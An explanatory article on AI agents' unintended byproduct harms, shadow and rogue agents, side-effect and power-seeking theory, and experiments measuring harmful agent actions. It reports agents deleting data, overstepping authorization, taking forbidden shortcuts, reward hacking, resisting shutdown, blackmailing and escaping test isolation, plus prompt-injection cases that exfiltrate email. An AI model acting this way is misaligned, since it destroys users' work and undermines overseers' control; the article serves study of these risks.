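# Unintended Byproducts of Task-Directed AI Agents, and Shadow and Rogue Agents in Organisations

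## What byproduct behaviour, shadow agents and rogue agents are

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and tools carry them out. People give agents ordinary office and programming work, and some of that work causes damage that nobody requested. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a 2024 case in which the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris let an agent log in to a computer, and the agent made system changes that left the computer unusable. Shlegeris had not asked for those changes, and no attacker was involved.

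Byproduct behaviour is harmful or unauthorised action that nobody asked for or designed, and that arises while an agent pursues its intended purpose (what someone built or deployed it to do). Two other terms appear in the same discussions, mostly in corporate security. A shadow agent is an AI agent working inside an organisation without the organisation's approval or knowledge. A rogue agent is an agent, approved or not, that acts outside its mandate, whatever the cause. The terms have separate histories, and security professionals use "rogue agent" in several incompatible ways.

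### How an agent works

An agent can take actions, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, attribute this difference to a control loop. A user types a task, and the model reads it and writes a next step, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The program around the model turns that text into an action and passes it to a tool, such as a web browser, a command line or an MCP server (a program that gives an agent tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard). The program then adds the tool's result to the text that the model reads, and the model writes the next step. Canale and Soulis call any software an agent if it connects to a model, runs this loop and has tools that act on its surroundings. By this definition, an agent can be a commercial coding assistant or a home-made script of a few dozen lines.

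An agent's permissions determine what its tools can reach. An agent on an employee's laptop usually runs with the employee's rights, so it can open, change or delete whatever the employee can. The loop itself does not limit those rights to what the task needs.

Trend Micro, a security company, observed in 2024 that agents pursue the goals people set for them but work out their own way there. That is most of their value, since a user who had to dictate every step could write a script instead. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, explain why better instructions cannot remove the risk altogether. An instruction in plain language states what the user wants done but leaves most of the limits unstated. Listing every constraint, rule and expectation that bears on the task is infeasible and would defeat the purpose of using plain language. The agent therefore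 has to infer the limits from context, from what people generally assume and from the security norms of the field.

Feedback adds to the difficulty because, when a step fails, the model receives the error message and tries another route, which the user may never have thought of, let alone ruled out. Jones and colleagues link security harms to instructions that omit something important and to users who hand over too much control. They classify the Shlegeris case as an example of handing over too much control.

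### Byproduct behaviour

Jones and colleagues speak of "unintended behaviours" and set four conditions, all of which an action has to meet:

1. The action departs from what the user intended, as far as one can infer the intention from the instruction.
2. It arises from benign input: the request is harmless, and nobody has tampered with the files, pages or messages that the agent reads.
3. It is unsafe, in that it breaks a safety constraint, stated or implied.
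4. It is more than a slip in execution: the agent directs its steps towards the harmful outcome.

Their example concerns SSH, the usual protocol for logging in to a computer remotely. An agent was asked to set up one restricted account. It should have changed the settings for that account only, but it turned on password login for the whole machine, which made the system easier to attack. The request and everything on the machine were harmless. Nobody had told the agent to leave the other settings unchanged, but any system administrator would have assumed that.

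An agent can also act against an intention that the user stated explicitly. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an email agent to confirm before acting, but it deleted about 200 messages without doing so. According to the consultancy AHEAD, the agent's working memory had filled up, and the instruction was lost when the software compressed it. It is debatable whether this was more than a slip, since the agent deleted the messages purposefully, but only because a technical fault had removed the instruction to confirm first.

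Harmless departures from the task do not count as byproduct behaviour. For security, Jones and colleagues count damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data and systems. They also include a series of steps that each look innocent but are unsafe together. Overreach is a broader term for any action beyond what the user or operator authorised, whether or not it does harm. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and sets its task. Much byproduct behaviour is overreach.

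The condition about slips is the hardest to apply. If an agent understands that the user wants to keep a file but clicks Delete instead of Save, Jones and colleagues call that a general mistake. They exclude such mistakes because more capable models should make fewer of them, whereas they think greater capability alone may not fix a failure to grasp and respect what the user wants. The owner loses the file either way, but an investigator needs to tell the two apart. That requires reading the reasoning the agent wrote before it acted, and Jones and colleagues concede that this text can misrepresent how the model arrived at the action. In the SSH case, they could see from the reasoning that the agent had taken the system-wide change for a requirement of the task. Without such a record, an observer would find only an altered setting and could not tell which kind of failure had caused it.

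None of this requires a hidden motive. Jones and colleagues describe the harmful steps as deliberate, but in a case like the SSH one they mean only that the agent meant to make the change, having misread the task. They treat research on scheming, in which an agent pursues a goal of its own, as a related but separate subject.

Byproducts must arise from benign input, which distinguishes them from prompt injection, where someone plants text in material that an agent reads so that the agent obeys it as an instruction. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) describes an office assistant asked to summarise an email thread. One message contains an attacker's hidden text, which causes the assistant to send earlier emails and attachments outside the company. The user's request was benign, but the attacker intended the harm. In misuse by the operator, the request itself is harmful, as when an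 operator orders a break-in and the agent carries it out. Both cases are designed behaviour, meaning behaviour that a developer, operator or attacker deliberately built in or asked for. Designed behaviour can also be harmless, as when an email agent sends reminders because its developer programmed it to.

In 2026, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both used the word "byproduct" to describe what AI agents did during tests. OpenAI applied it to the actions of models that got past isolation controls during a security test in July and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In an AISI test the same month, agents tried to deceive real people, and AISI's *Incident Report* describes the deception as "a by-product of pursuing the task". Both tests were hacking exercises, so the input was less clearly benign than a request to set up an account,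 but neither organisation had asked for action against outsiders.

### From shadow IT to shadow agents

Whether an organisation has approved an agent is a separate matter, and the vocabulary for it is older than generative AI. Shadow IT is technology that people use in an organisation without formal approval from its IT department. Canale and Soulis take this definition from Silic and Back, and stress that the motives are mostly ordinary. A business unit needs a tool sooner than the IT department can supply it, and cloud services and personal devices make it easy to get one. Data then end up with a provider the organisation has never heard of, and the organisation cannot apply security controls or legal duties to a system it has not listed.

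Generative AI brought shadow AI, the use of AI systems without the organisation's approval. At first this meant employees pasting text into a chatbot in a web browser. Canale and Soulis recall that Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. A company that watches its web traffic has some chance of noticing such uploads. An agent is harder to spot because it runs on the employee's machine and can reach its model by routes other than a web page. Besides leaking documents, as a chatbot can, an unapproved agent can rewrite or delete them.

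Google Cloud did much to popularise the term "shadow agent". In September 2025, two members of its security office, Chuvakin and Kaganovich (2025), published *Blocking shadow agents won’t work. Here’s a more secure way forward*, which described a progression from employees' own devices to shadow IT, shadow AI and then shadow agents. They acknowledged that the threat "has yet to materialize" and illustrated it with invented office stories. By early November, Google Cloud's *Cybersecurity Forecast 2026* had brought the term to a wider audience. It predicted that employees would deploy agents on their own, creating "invisible, uncontrolled pipelines" for sensitive data. The trade press took up the term immediately, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the "shadow agent challenge" on 4 November.

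Google Cloud predicted that employees "will independently deploy" agents. An article on the technology site ITWeb, which quotes an executive of a Google Cloud partner firm, cites the same forecast for the claim that employees are "already independently deploying" them, but nothing in the forecast supports the change of tense. Google Cloud also has a related product to sell. Its *What's new in IAM*, an announcement about access management, promises an inventory that will distinguish shadow agents from sanctioned ones. The term therefore spread through companies with an interest in the problem, at a time when its originators could not point to an actual case. That is a reason to ask for numbers, but it doesn't show that shadow agents don't exist.

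The planned inventory shows that "shadow" refers to an agent's status in a register. A shadow agent stops being one when the organisation approves it, even if the program, its work and the laptop it runs on stay the same.

### The senses of "rogue"

"Rogue" is a less precise term. In 2024 Trend Micro defined rogue AI as AI that acts against the interests of its creators, its users or humanity in general, and divided it into three kinds by cause. A malicious rogue is installed by an attacker on somebody else's system, where it does what the attacker wants. A subverted rogue is a legitimate system that an attacker has redirected, for instance by prompt injection. An accidental rogue results from human error or the limits of the technology, such as wrong settings, poor testing or excessive permissions. Byproducts belong in the accidental category, but Trend Micro's version of it is much broader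 and includes systems that merely return made-up answers. In a later instalment Trend Micro added that AI systems, as well as humans, can cause accidental rogues.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community whose lists of common risks many security teams use as a baseline, lists "Rogue Agents" tenth among its risks for agents. It published that list on 9 December 2025 and still offers the same edition a year later (OWASP, 2025). The people who led the work have described rogue agents in more than one way. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), refers to "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". The slides that Sotiropoulos presented a month later have "compromised or malicious agents" in an overview still marked as a release candidate, and "misaligned or compromised" on the entry's own page.

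Other companies' summaries differ in the same way. Snyk's training course *Rogue agents* describes such agents as "malicious or compromised", while Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* refers to agents "drifting or being compromised".

"Malicious" and "compromised" imply that a person with bad intentions is behind the agent, whereas "misaligned" and "drifting" do not. The OWASP leaders' chosen example strongly suggests that the wider reading, which includes agents with no attacker behind them, is right. In that example, the coding agent of the company Replit invented a maintenance task for itself and deleted a production database, with no attacker involved. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* (the title uses OWASP's code for the entry) also describes the entry as covering how an agent behaves once it has begun to diverge, however the divergence started. This includes reward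 hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) lists "rogue actions" among the key risks of agents. The term applies to single acts and leaves open whether the agent as a whole is rogue.

Newspapers use the word "rogue" more freely. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists one headline about "OpenAI's rogue agent" and another about "rogue AI incidents" under the Hugging Face break-in. The word will suggest rebellion to most readers, but according to OpenAI's own account, the models were trying to solve the exercise it had set them. The headlines and the account can both be right only if "rogue" describes what the agents did without implying why they did it.

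### Status and conduct

An approved agent can therefore go rogue, and a shadow agent can do exactly what its user wants. An agent's mandate is the task and limits its deployer set. A shadow agent's deployer is usually an employee, since the organisation never gave the agent a mandate. The table below shows the combinations of approval and conduct. Its examples are industry illustrations, including one from a Google guide to agent security, not documented incidents.

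| | Inside its mandate | Outside its mandate (rogue agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved agent | In an example from Google, a warranty-claims agent sorts a customer's complaint and passes it to specialised agents, within set security boundaries. | In an example from PointGuard AI, an agent with orders to cut costs deletes the company's production backups. |
| Unapproved agent (shadow agent) | In a story by Chuvakin and Kaganovich, a marketing manager tells a consumer agent to find out more about customers' tastes, and it fills the company database with personal details from the web. | In another story by Chuvakin and Kaganovich, a sales director's email agent mistakes a client for a new one and sends out a welcome message containing confidential financial plans. |

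The marketing manager's agent does harm without going rogue. It does broadly what the manager asked, but its data collection breaks the company's privacy policy and data-protection law. The fault lies in the request and in the lack of anyone to check it. The cost-cutting agent, by contrast, has every approval it needs, so a company that tracked down all its shadow agents would still lose its backups. Approval from the IT department would not by itself have stopped the sales director's agent from sending the email. Chuvakin and Kaganovich argue for approved agents because they can come with safeguards, and those safeguards would have to prevent such an email.

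An agent can also exceed its mandate while staying within its permissions. Snyk builds its course around a fictional agent, Indexer, that catalogues documents from a few approved collections. After reading a planted memo, Indexer starts following links into other files. It has permission to open them all, so investigators later find no policy violation, but it is acting outside its mandate. That makes Indexer rogue, but its behaviour is not a byproduct, because somebody planted the memo.

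Microsoft describes a similar problem without an attacker, in which a system can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a human would be unlikely to approve, because the boundaries were unclear or the permissions too broad. The model, tools and permissions were designed, but nobody designed the step itself. If the operator never made the boundaries clear, investigators have to infer the agent's mandate from the same incomplete instructions that the agent had.

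## Theory: why pursuing a goal produces side effects

AI researchers studied the problem of incomplete instructions before anyone could type a task to an agent. In 2016, much of the work on agents concerned reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns which actions earn more of it. A designer writes the rule that assigns the reward, called the reward function or objective. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) asked what happens when that rule leaves something out.

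### What the objective leaves out

Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over if that is quicker, since the reward is the same whether or not the vase breaks. They call such damage a negative side effect. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives the agent no reason to protect the rest, so an agent that optimises it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain.

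The designer can subtract points for broken vases, but the robot can also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such possibility. Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings roughly as they like them, so an arbitrary change is more likely to spoil something than to improve it. The same is true of a company's server, where many files exist because somebody wanted them.

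For an AI agent, the user's request takes the place of the reward function, and Jones and colleagues describe the request as an imperfect proxy for what the user wants. The robot gets no information about vases from a reward function that has no term for them. A language model, however, has learned about vases and production databases from a great deal of text, so it can often infer a limit that the user left out. An omission therefore leads to harm only if the agent fails to infer the limit or gives it too little weight.

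### Steps that help with almost any goal

An omitted limit might lead an agent to break something in its way. Intelligent agents with quite different tasks are also likely to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, because those aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals. Stephen Omohundro made an early version of this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom called it the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012. For an office agent, the obvious candidates are passwords, computing resources and staying switched on until the job is done.

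Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into a theorem. They model the world as a Markov decision process: a finite set of states, in each of which the agent chooses an action, with fixed probabilities for the state that comes next. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward. They define the power of a state *s* as

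$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here *R* is a reward function, and *V\*<sub>R</sub>*(*s*, γ) is the most reward an agent can collect from *s* onwards under *R*. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the state the agent already occupies, because the agent has no control over it. 𝔼 averages over many possible reward functions, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A state has high power if an agent starting there could do well under many different objectives.

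The proof rests on symmetry. Suppose an agent reaches a fork where the left path ends in one final state and the right path offers a choice of three. There are 24 ways to distribute four different rewards among the four final states, and in 18 of them the highest reward lies on the right. For every distribution that favours left, swapping two rewards produces one that favours right. Turner and colleagues use "most reward functions" to mean that, among the rearrangements of a reward function, at least as many favour the side with more options as favour the other side. Shutdown is a single state with no exit, so under most reward functions an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time will avoid it.

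The theorem covers optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. The theorem also counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas designers choose reward functions deliberately. A coding agent with a half-hour task also differs greatly from one that maximises average reward for ever. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) summarises two philosophical objections: the timing and dominance of convergent drives may be more limited than the classic accounts suggest, and agents with different goals may naturally take different intermediate steps.

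Instrumental convergence also does not explain needless destruction well. Turner and colleagues point out that optimal policies should tend to avoid breaking a vase immediately, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. The argument better explains why an agent would collect credentials or keep itself running than why it would delete data.

### Training that rewards completion

Both arguments apply only to systems that pursue a goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Hot Mess of AI* that a language model before reinforcement learning is not an optimiser, and that developers have to train it to act as one. The reward they use for this training can have the gap that Amodei and colleagues described. *MAGE* (2026), which trains language agents on games and similar tasks, gives 10 points for success and −10 for failure. It subtracts half a point for an invalid action and up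 to one point for a long response. The total does not depend on what else the agent changed. That may be harmless in a game, but an agent rewarded this way on a shared server would still earn 10 points for success even if it deleted a colleague's files along the way.

More careful grading helps only if the grader looks for side effects. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) explains that a marking scheme cannot list in advance every way a task might go wrong, such as an unrequested item in a shopping cart. It proposes a separate check of the full record of the agent's steps. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) describes coding agents that overstepped their limits while appearing to finish the job. Tests of the finished work did not reveal these violations, so a developer who used those tests as the training signal would reward such runs as highly as clean ones.

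In reward hacking, an agent earns reward without doing the intended task. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, so it covers the mess or disables its own vision. A side effect, by contrast, occurs when the agent does the task but also changes something else. An agent that deletes a colleague's failing test so that the remaining tests pass does both, because it games the measure and destroys the colleague's work.

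Alparslan and colleagues tested whether rewarding success steadily strengthens instrumental habits during training. They used OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model whose developers released copies from successive stages. They gave each copy the same 76 prompts, and a second model judged whether the answers expressed reasoning such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. The share of answers that did was 25.0% before preference training and reinforcement learning, rose to 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, and fell to 11.8% by the end. The height of the peak is doubtful because two judge models agreed on only 55% of the answers at that point, compared with 88% at the end. The rewards came from tasks whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics and coding, and the test measured what the model wrote without giving it anything to act on. The result is therefore evidence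 against a simple rule that more reinforcement learning means more power-seeking, but it provides little evidence about agents trained on long office tasks.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has to repair a faulty system and lacks a credential. It can ask a person for one, or delete a storage volume and start afresh. The choice resembles the one behind a deletion at the software company PocketOS, but the numbers here are invented. Score each plan as 10 times its chance of success, minus its cost to the agent in time and effort:

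- Asking has a 0.9 chance of success and costs 5, because the agent must wait. It scores 9 − 5 = 4.
- Deleting has a 0.95 chance of success and costs 1. It scores 9.5 − 1 = 8.5.

The agent deletes the volume, but its score omits a 10% risk that the volume holds data worth 1,000. Including that risk would subtract an expected loss of 100, so deletion would score 8.5 − 100 = −91.5. Omitting this one term was enough to make the agent choose deletion, without any malice.

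An agent might also take the loss into account but give it too little weight. If λ is that weight, deletion scores 8.5 − 100λ, while asking still scores 4 because it endangers nothing. The two plans tie when 100λ = 4.5, or λ = 0.045. Above that value the agent asks, so even a twentieth of the weight the owner gives the loss is enough to prevent the deletion.

A small λ prevents the deletion only if the agent has estimated the risk correctly. If the agent mistakes the volume for a test copy and puts the risk at 0.1%, the expected loss is 1. Deletion then scores 7.5 even when λ is 1, so the agent deletes the owner's data although it gives its loss as much weight as the owner does.

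The points deducted for asking account for 4 of the 4.5 points between the plans. If somebody answered quickly enough to reduce that deduction to 0.5, the plans would tie without any penalty. If nobody answered, asking would score −5, and λ would have to exceed 0.135, three times the earlier value, to prevent the deletion.

### Penalties for impact

Researchers have tried to supply the missing term without listing every vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract from the task reward a penalty β · *d*, where *d* measures how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline and β sets how much that matters. Their measure, relative reachability, is

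$$d(x,b)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{y}\max\big(0,\;A(b,y)-A(x,y)\big)$$

In this formula, *x* is the current state and *b* is the baseline, for instance the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. *N* is the number of possible states, and *y* stands for each of them in turn. *A*(*x*, *y*) measures how easily the agent can get from *x* to *y*, from 0 if it can never get there to 1 if it is already there. The formula gives the average, over all states, of how much harder each is to reach from *x* than from *b*, counting any that are easier to reach as zero.

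If half of all possible states have the volume's data intact and no backup exists, deletion makes those states unreachable and *d* is about 0.5. With a good backup, the agent could restore the data and the penalty would be close to zero. The formula captures irreversibility well but does not measure value, so scrap data and customer records count equally if they account for equally many states.

The baseline that a side-effect penalty uses for comparison can create new problems. If the penalty compares the world with its starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people cause. In a simulated sushi restaurant built by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it. If the penalty instead compares the world with one in which the agent never acted, the agent can earn a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor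 belt, then put it back to be smashed, which cancels the penalty. To avoid both problems, Krakovna and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing for that one step, and simulate what follows from each to catch delayed harm.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, changes the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* to

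$$R_{AUP}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

*R*(*s*, *a*) is the task reward. The auxiliary reward functions *R<sub>i</sub>* represent other things somebody might want, and *Q<sub>R<sub>i</sub></sub>*(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could still collect under one of them after taking action *a* in state *s*. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The numerator adds up how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve each auxiliary goal, and the denominator puts that change on a common scale. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

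The vertical bars mean that the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. It would penalise an agent for giving itself administrator rights, whereas relative reachability would not penalise the added options. The penalty therefore addresses instrumental convergence as well as breakage. In small grid worlds, as few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to prevent a side effect that nobody had specified. The basic version still failed a test with an off-switch, because it measured effects only one step ahead and missed most of the benefit of disabling the switch.

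These methods are hard to move from a grid to a company's computers. Relative reachability averages over all states, and nobody can list the states of a network full of files, accounts and half-finished work. Attainable utility preservation needs the best achievable reward for every auxiliary goal, which a program can learn for a grid of a few dozen squares but not for an office. Overman and Bayati (2026) add in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that the method offers no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often violations will occur.

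"Doing nothing" is ambiguous too. Amodei and colleagues noted that a robot carrying a heavy box cannot safely just stop, and an agent halfway through a database migration is in a similar position. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions a reference point that suits office work better, an agent that always hands the decision to a human. But Kosoy proposed this reference point in 2021 for judging performance, not for measuring impact.

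Overman and Bayati adapt the idea to language models by replacing the uncomputable quantities with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller models. The agent proposes several actions, including a cautious default such as deferring to a person, and each overseer scores every action. The penalty is the total difference between an action's scores and the default's, and the system picks the action with the best balance of usefulness and penalty. After each step, the system raises λ if the outcome was harmful and otherwise lowers it slightly, so that the long-run rate of harm settles at a level the operator has chosen. The method kept harm close to the chosen rate in coding tests, but the researchers had told the agent to plant the flaws, so those tests did not cover unintended behaviour.

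Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. In the deletion example, λ would rise only after the agent had deleted the data. The overseers must also recognise that deletion differs from the default. An overseer that mistakes the volume for a test copy will miss the danger, as the agent did.

### Optimising or misreading

All of these calculations assume that an agent weighs plans, which it may not do. A language model is first trained to predict the next word of human text. It might delete a volume because similar commands follow similar errors in that text, or because it mistook the volume for something else. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites work that traces one such habit, guessing a missing detail instead of asking, to this training. In its own tests with ambiguous contacts, none of the trained versions learned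 to ask. Jones and colleagues, who provoked hundreds of harmful actions with harmless requests, also attribute the harm to misread intentions.

The two accounts make different predictions:

| What changes | If the agent optimises for completion | If the agent imitates, guesses or misreads |
|---|---|---|
| The task gets harder because the approved route is blocked | It takes forbidden shortcuts that finish the job more often. | It makes more errors, with no special pull towards useful shortcuts. |
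| The task gets harder because it needs more steps | It fails in the same direction each time. | Its failures vary more from one run to the next. |
| The instruction states the limit more clearly | Little changes, unless the agent also gives the limit more weight. | Harm falls sharply. |
| The shortcut stops being useful | It stops taking the shortcut. | Little changes. |

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested several of these predictions on ten models. They built seven office-like computer tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as taking cloud credits from another team without finance approval, and varied one condition at a time over 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of all runs, and in 1.9% of runs in the baseline condition, which forbade the shortcut and left the approved procedure available. Blocking the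 approved procedure raised this rate by 15.7 percentage points. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models used it in about 8% of runs if it helped with the task and in less than 1% if it didn't. Both results favour optimisation as the explanation for why models take shortcuts.

Vague rules raised the rate by 4.8 points over the baseline, as the misreading account predicts. But in 69 of the 83 cases where the records supported a task-directed shortcut as the explanation, the model had opened the policy or another document stating the limit before it acted. In 74 of the 83, it had tried the approved route first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that opening a policy does not prove understanding it.

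Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference, but the worked example suggests that this result is compatible with the optimisation account. When asking works nearly as well as deleting, raising the value of success lifts both scores almost equally. Doubling that value from 10 to 20 widens the gap between the scores only from 4.5 to 5. The models finished 98.9% of tasks when the approved route was open, so higher stakes gave them little reason to leave it. A sharper test would combine high stakes with a blocked route, which the experiment did not do.

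The results also differ greatly between models. Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none. Even with the route blocked, most runs ended without a shortcut, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of strategic planning against users. Behaviour alone also cannot rule out imitation, because human writing often describes people taking shortcuts when the proper channel fails.

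Evidence on clearer instructions is also hard to interpret. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in 2025, some models interfered with their own shutdown in order to finish a task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that Grok 4 still avoided shutdown in 67% of runs after the researchers specified that it should allow shutdown even at the expense of the task. The rate was 2% when they wrote that allowing shutdown took priority over literally any other instruction. Simple misreading is consistent with the 2% but does not easily explain the 67%. Optimisation can explain both, because the last wording also ranked shutdown above the task and so changed what counted as success. The paper questions the wider conclusion and argues that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

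The misreading account fits the evidence best on long tasks. Hägele and colleagues split a model's errors into bias, the part that recurs when the model repeats a task, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. An agent that consistently pursued the wrong goal would show mostly bias. In four models or model families from 2025, the share of error due to variance grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions, even when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

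Most of those errors, however, were wrong answers and failed software tests, and few involved damage. The split between bias and variance also doesn't exactly match the two accounts. A model that misreads an instruction the same way every time shows bias, and an optimiser choosing between two nearly equal plans may show variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that their results make research on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important.

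Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested more directly whether a model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, weighs goals against harms. They had it compare pairs of goals by importance and pairs of harms by severity, and built a scale from each set of answers. Then they presented conflicts in which it could keep a goal only by doing harm. A simple sum of the two scales explained more than half of the variation in its responses to conflicts they had held back. The scoring rule in the deletion example would produce roughly this result, which would be unlikely if the model were guessing. But the model was answering with a single word. In simulated office environments, its rate of harmful action was low mainly because many runs never reached a decision either way.

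Both accounts probably describe part of what agents do, and a small follow-up by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues suggests that remedies for either can help. They reran the blocked-route condition with the two Gemini models on the tasks that had produced the most shortcuts, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding the models of the policy, which should help an agent that has overlooked the rule, cut this to 4 runs. Giving them an approved way to report the obstacle instead, which lets an optimising agent finish honestly, also cut it to 4. Most of the remaining shortcuts came from the cloud-budget task, where the models had a tool that could solve the problem immediately by moving another team's credits.

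## Experiments: how often benign tasks lead to harmful actions

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues offered agents a forbidden shortcut and counted how often the agents took it. Earlier experiments applied much more pressure. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave models control of an email account at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. This showed that such behaviour was possible, but few office tasks involve both a threat to the model and the means of blackmail. As Jones and colleagues note, the Anthropic researchers built these scenarios by hand around a threat to the model or a conflict between goals.

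Newer models avoid at least some forbidden shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.6 took none of those that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues offered it, but nobody threatened it in those tests. A written prohibition also made the right choice clearer than it is in most real work, where the request is harmless and the user doesn't state the limits. The security company Irregular reported in March 2026 that agents given routine assignments in a simulated company bypassed security controls, although nobody had asked them to attack anything.

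### Rewording harmless requests

Jones and colleagues, who count behaviour as unintended only if the input was benign, built a program called AutoElicit to search for harmful behaviour that meets this definition. It starts from OSWorld, a standard set of tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer. Some tasks involve only the operating system, while others use several applications, such as an email program and a spreadsheet. For each task, a language model proposed a plausible harm and a small rewording that would make it more likely. Three models then scored the proposals. The new request had to sound like something a user would write, allow a safe reading and never ask for the harm. This left 361 rewordings, or "seeds", of 66 tasks.

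An agent then carried out each reworded request. If the agent did no harm, another model studied the record of the run and revised the wording, for up to ten rounds. Each new version had to pass the same check for realism and harmlessness.

In the SSH case, an agent setting up one restricted account turned on password login for the whole machine. Its task was a slight rewording of an OSWorld task that already involved sensitive settings. The rewording left the task harmless but made it more ambiguous. Password login is a weaker access control than the one the machine had used, so the change weakened security for every user.

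Other cases turn on a single added phrase:

- A user asked an agent to address a payment reminder to students who owed tuition, and to include "any supporting finance documents for context". The agent attached a file that showed every student's payment status.
- A user asked for a project folder to be cleared of untracked files before an upload. The project had no saved history, so every file counted as untracked. The agent deleted them all and uploaded an empty update.
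- A user asked an agent to keep a log file current. The agent started a background program that would add to the file indefinitely and could eventually fill the disk.

The deletion is clearly a failure, because nobody who wants to upload a project wants it to be empty. The log file is more debatable because the user asked for continuous updates, and a hurried human assistant might also have attached the tuition record. AutoElicit selects for requests like these, where the literal wording leads towards harm that an agent can avoid only by using common sense.

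Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and relatively cheap model, did harm in up to 72.5% of the operating-system seeds and 60.8% of the multi-application seeds. Jones and colleagues had first run each original task five times and dropped any that already caused harm, which left 109 operating-system and 194 multi-application seeds out of 361. OpenAI's Operator agent did harm in 81.6% and 67.8% of its seeds, respectively. The larger Claude 4.5 Opus did harm in 85.0% and 86.7% of 60 seeds of each kind, but they did not filter its seeds in the same way, so its figures are not strictly comparable.

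A model judged these outcomes and somewhat overreported harm. Three researchers confirmed 79.5% of the harmful verdicts they reviewed and agreed with 98% of a sample of 50 harmless verdicts. The model overreported harm more in some conditions. On the operating-system seeds that had produced the worst harm with Haiku, it found harm from Opus 4.5 in 93.3%, but the researchers confirmed harm in only 56.7%. Most of the harm was moderate. With GPT-5 revising the requests, about one seed in ten led to harm that the judge rated high or critical.

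Other models show the same weakness. Jones and colleagues tested seven other agents on 117 human-verified wordings, running each wording three times. Depending on the agent, between 35.0% and 53.8% of the wordings caused harm at least once. Claude Opus 4.6 did harm in 80% of the most severe operating-system seeds and 70% of the multi-application ones, according to the automatic judge and a preliminary human screening. This model had a clean record on forbidden shortcuts, so it apparently respects written limits much more reliably than limits it has to infer. That supports the misreading account for this kind of harm. Across hundreds of wordings that caused harm, agents repeatedly failed to preserve data or keep changes narrow unless the user told them to.

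### Going beyond the instruction

An agent can overstep its authorization without doing any damage. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Emily, who asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few messages. These were only promotions and other unimportant mail, so a test for damage would pass the agent, even though Emily had only asked for advice.

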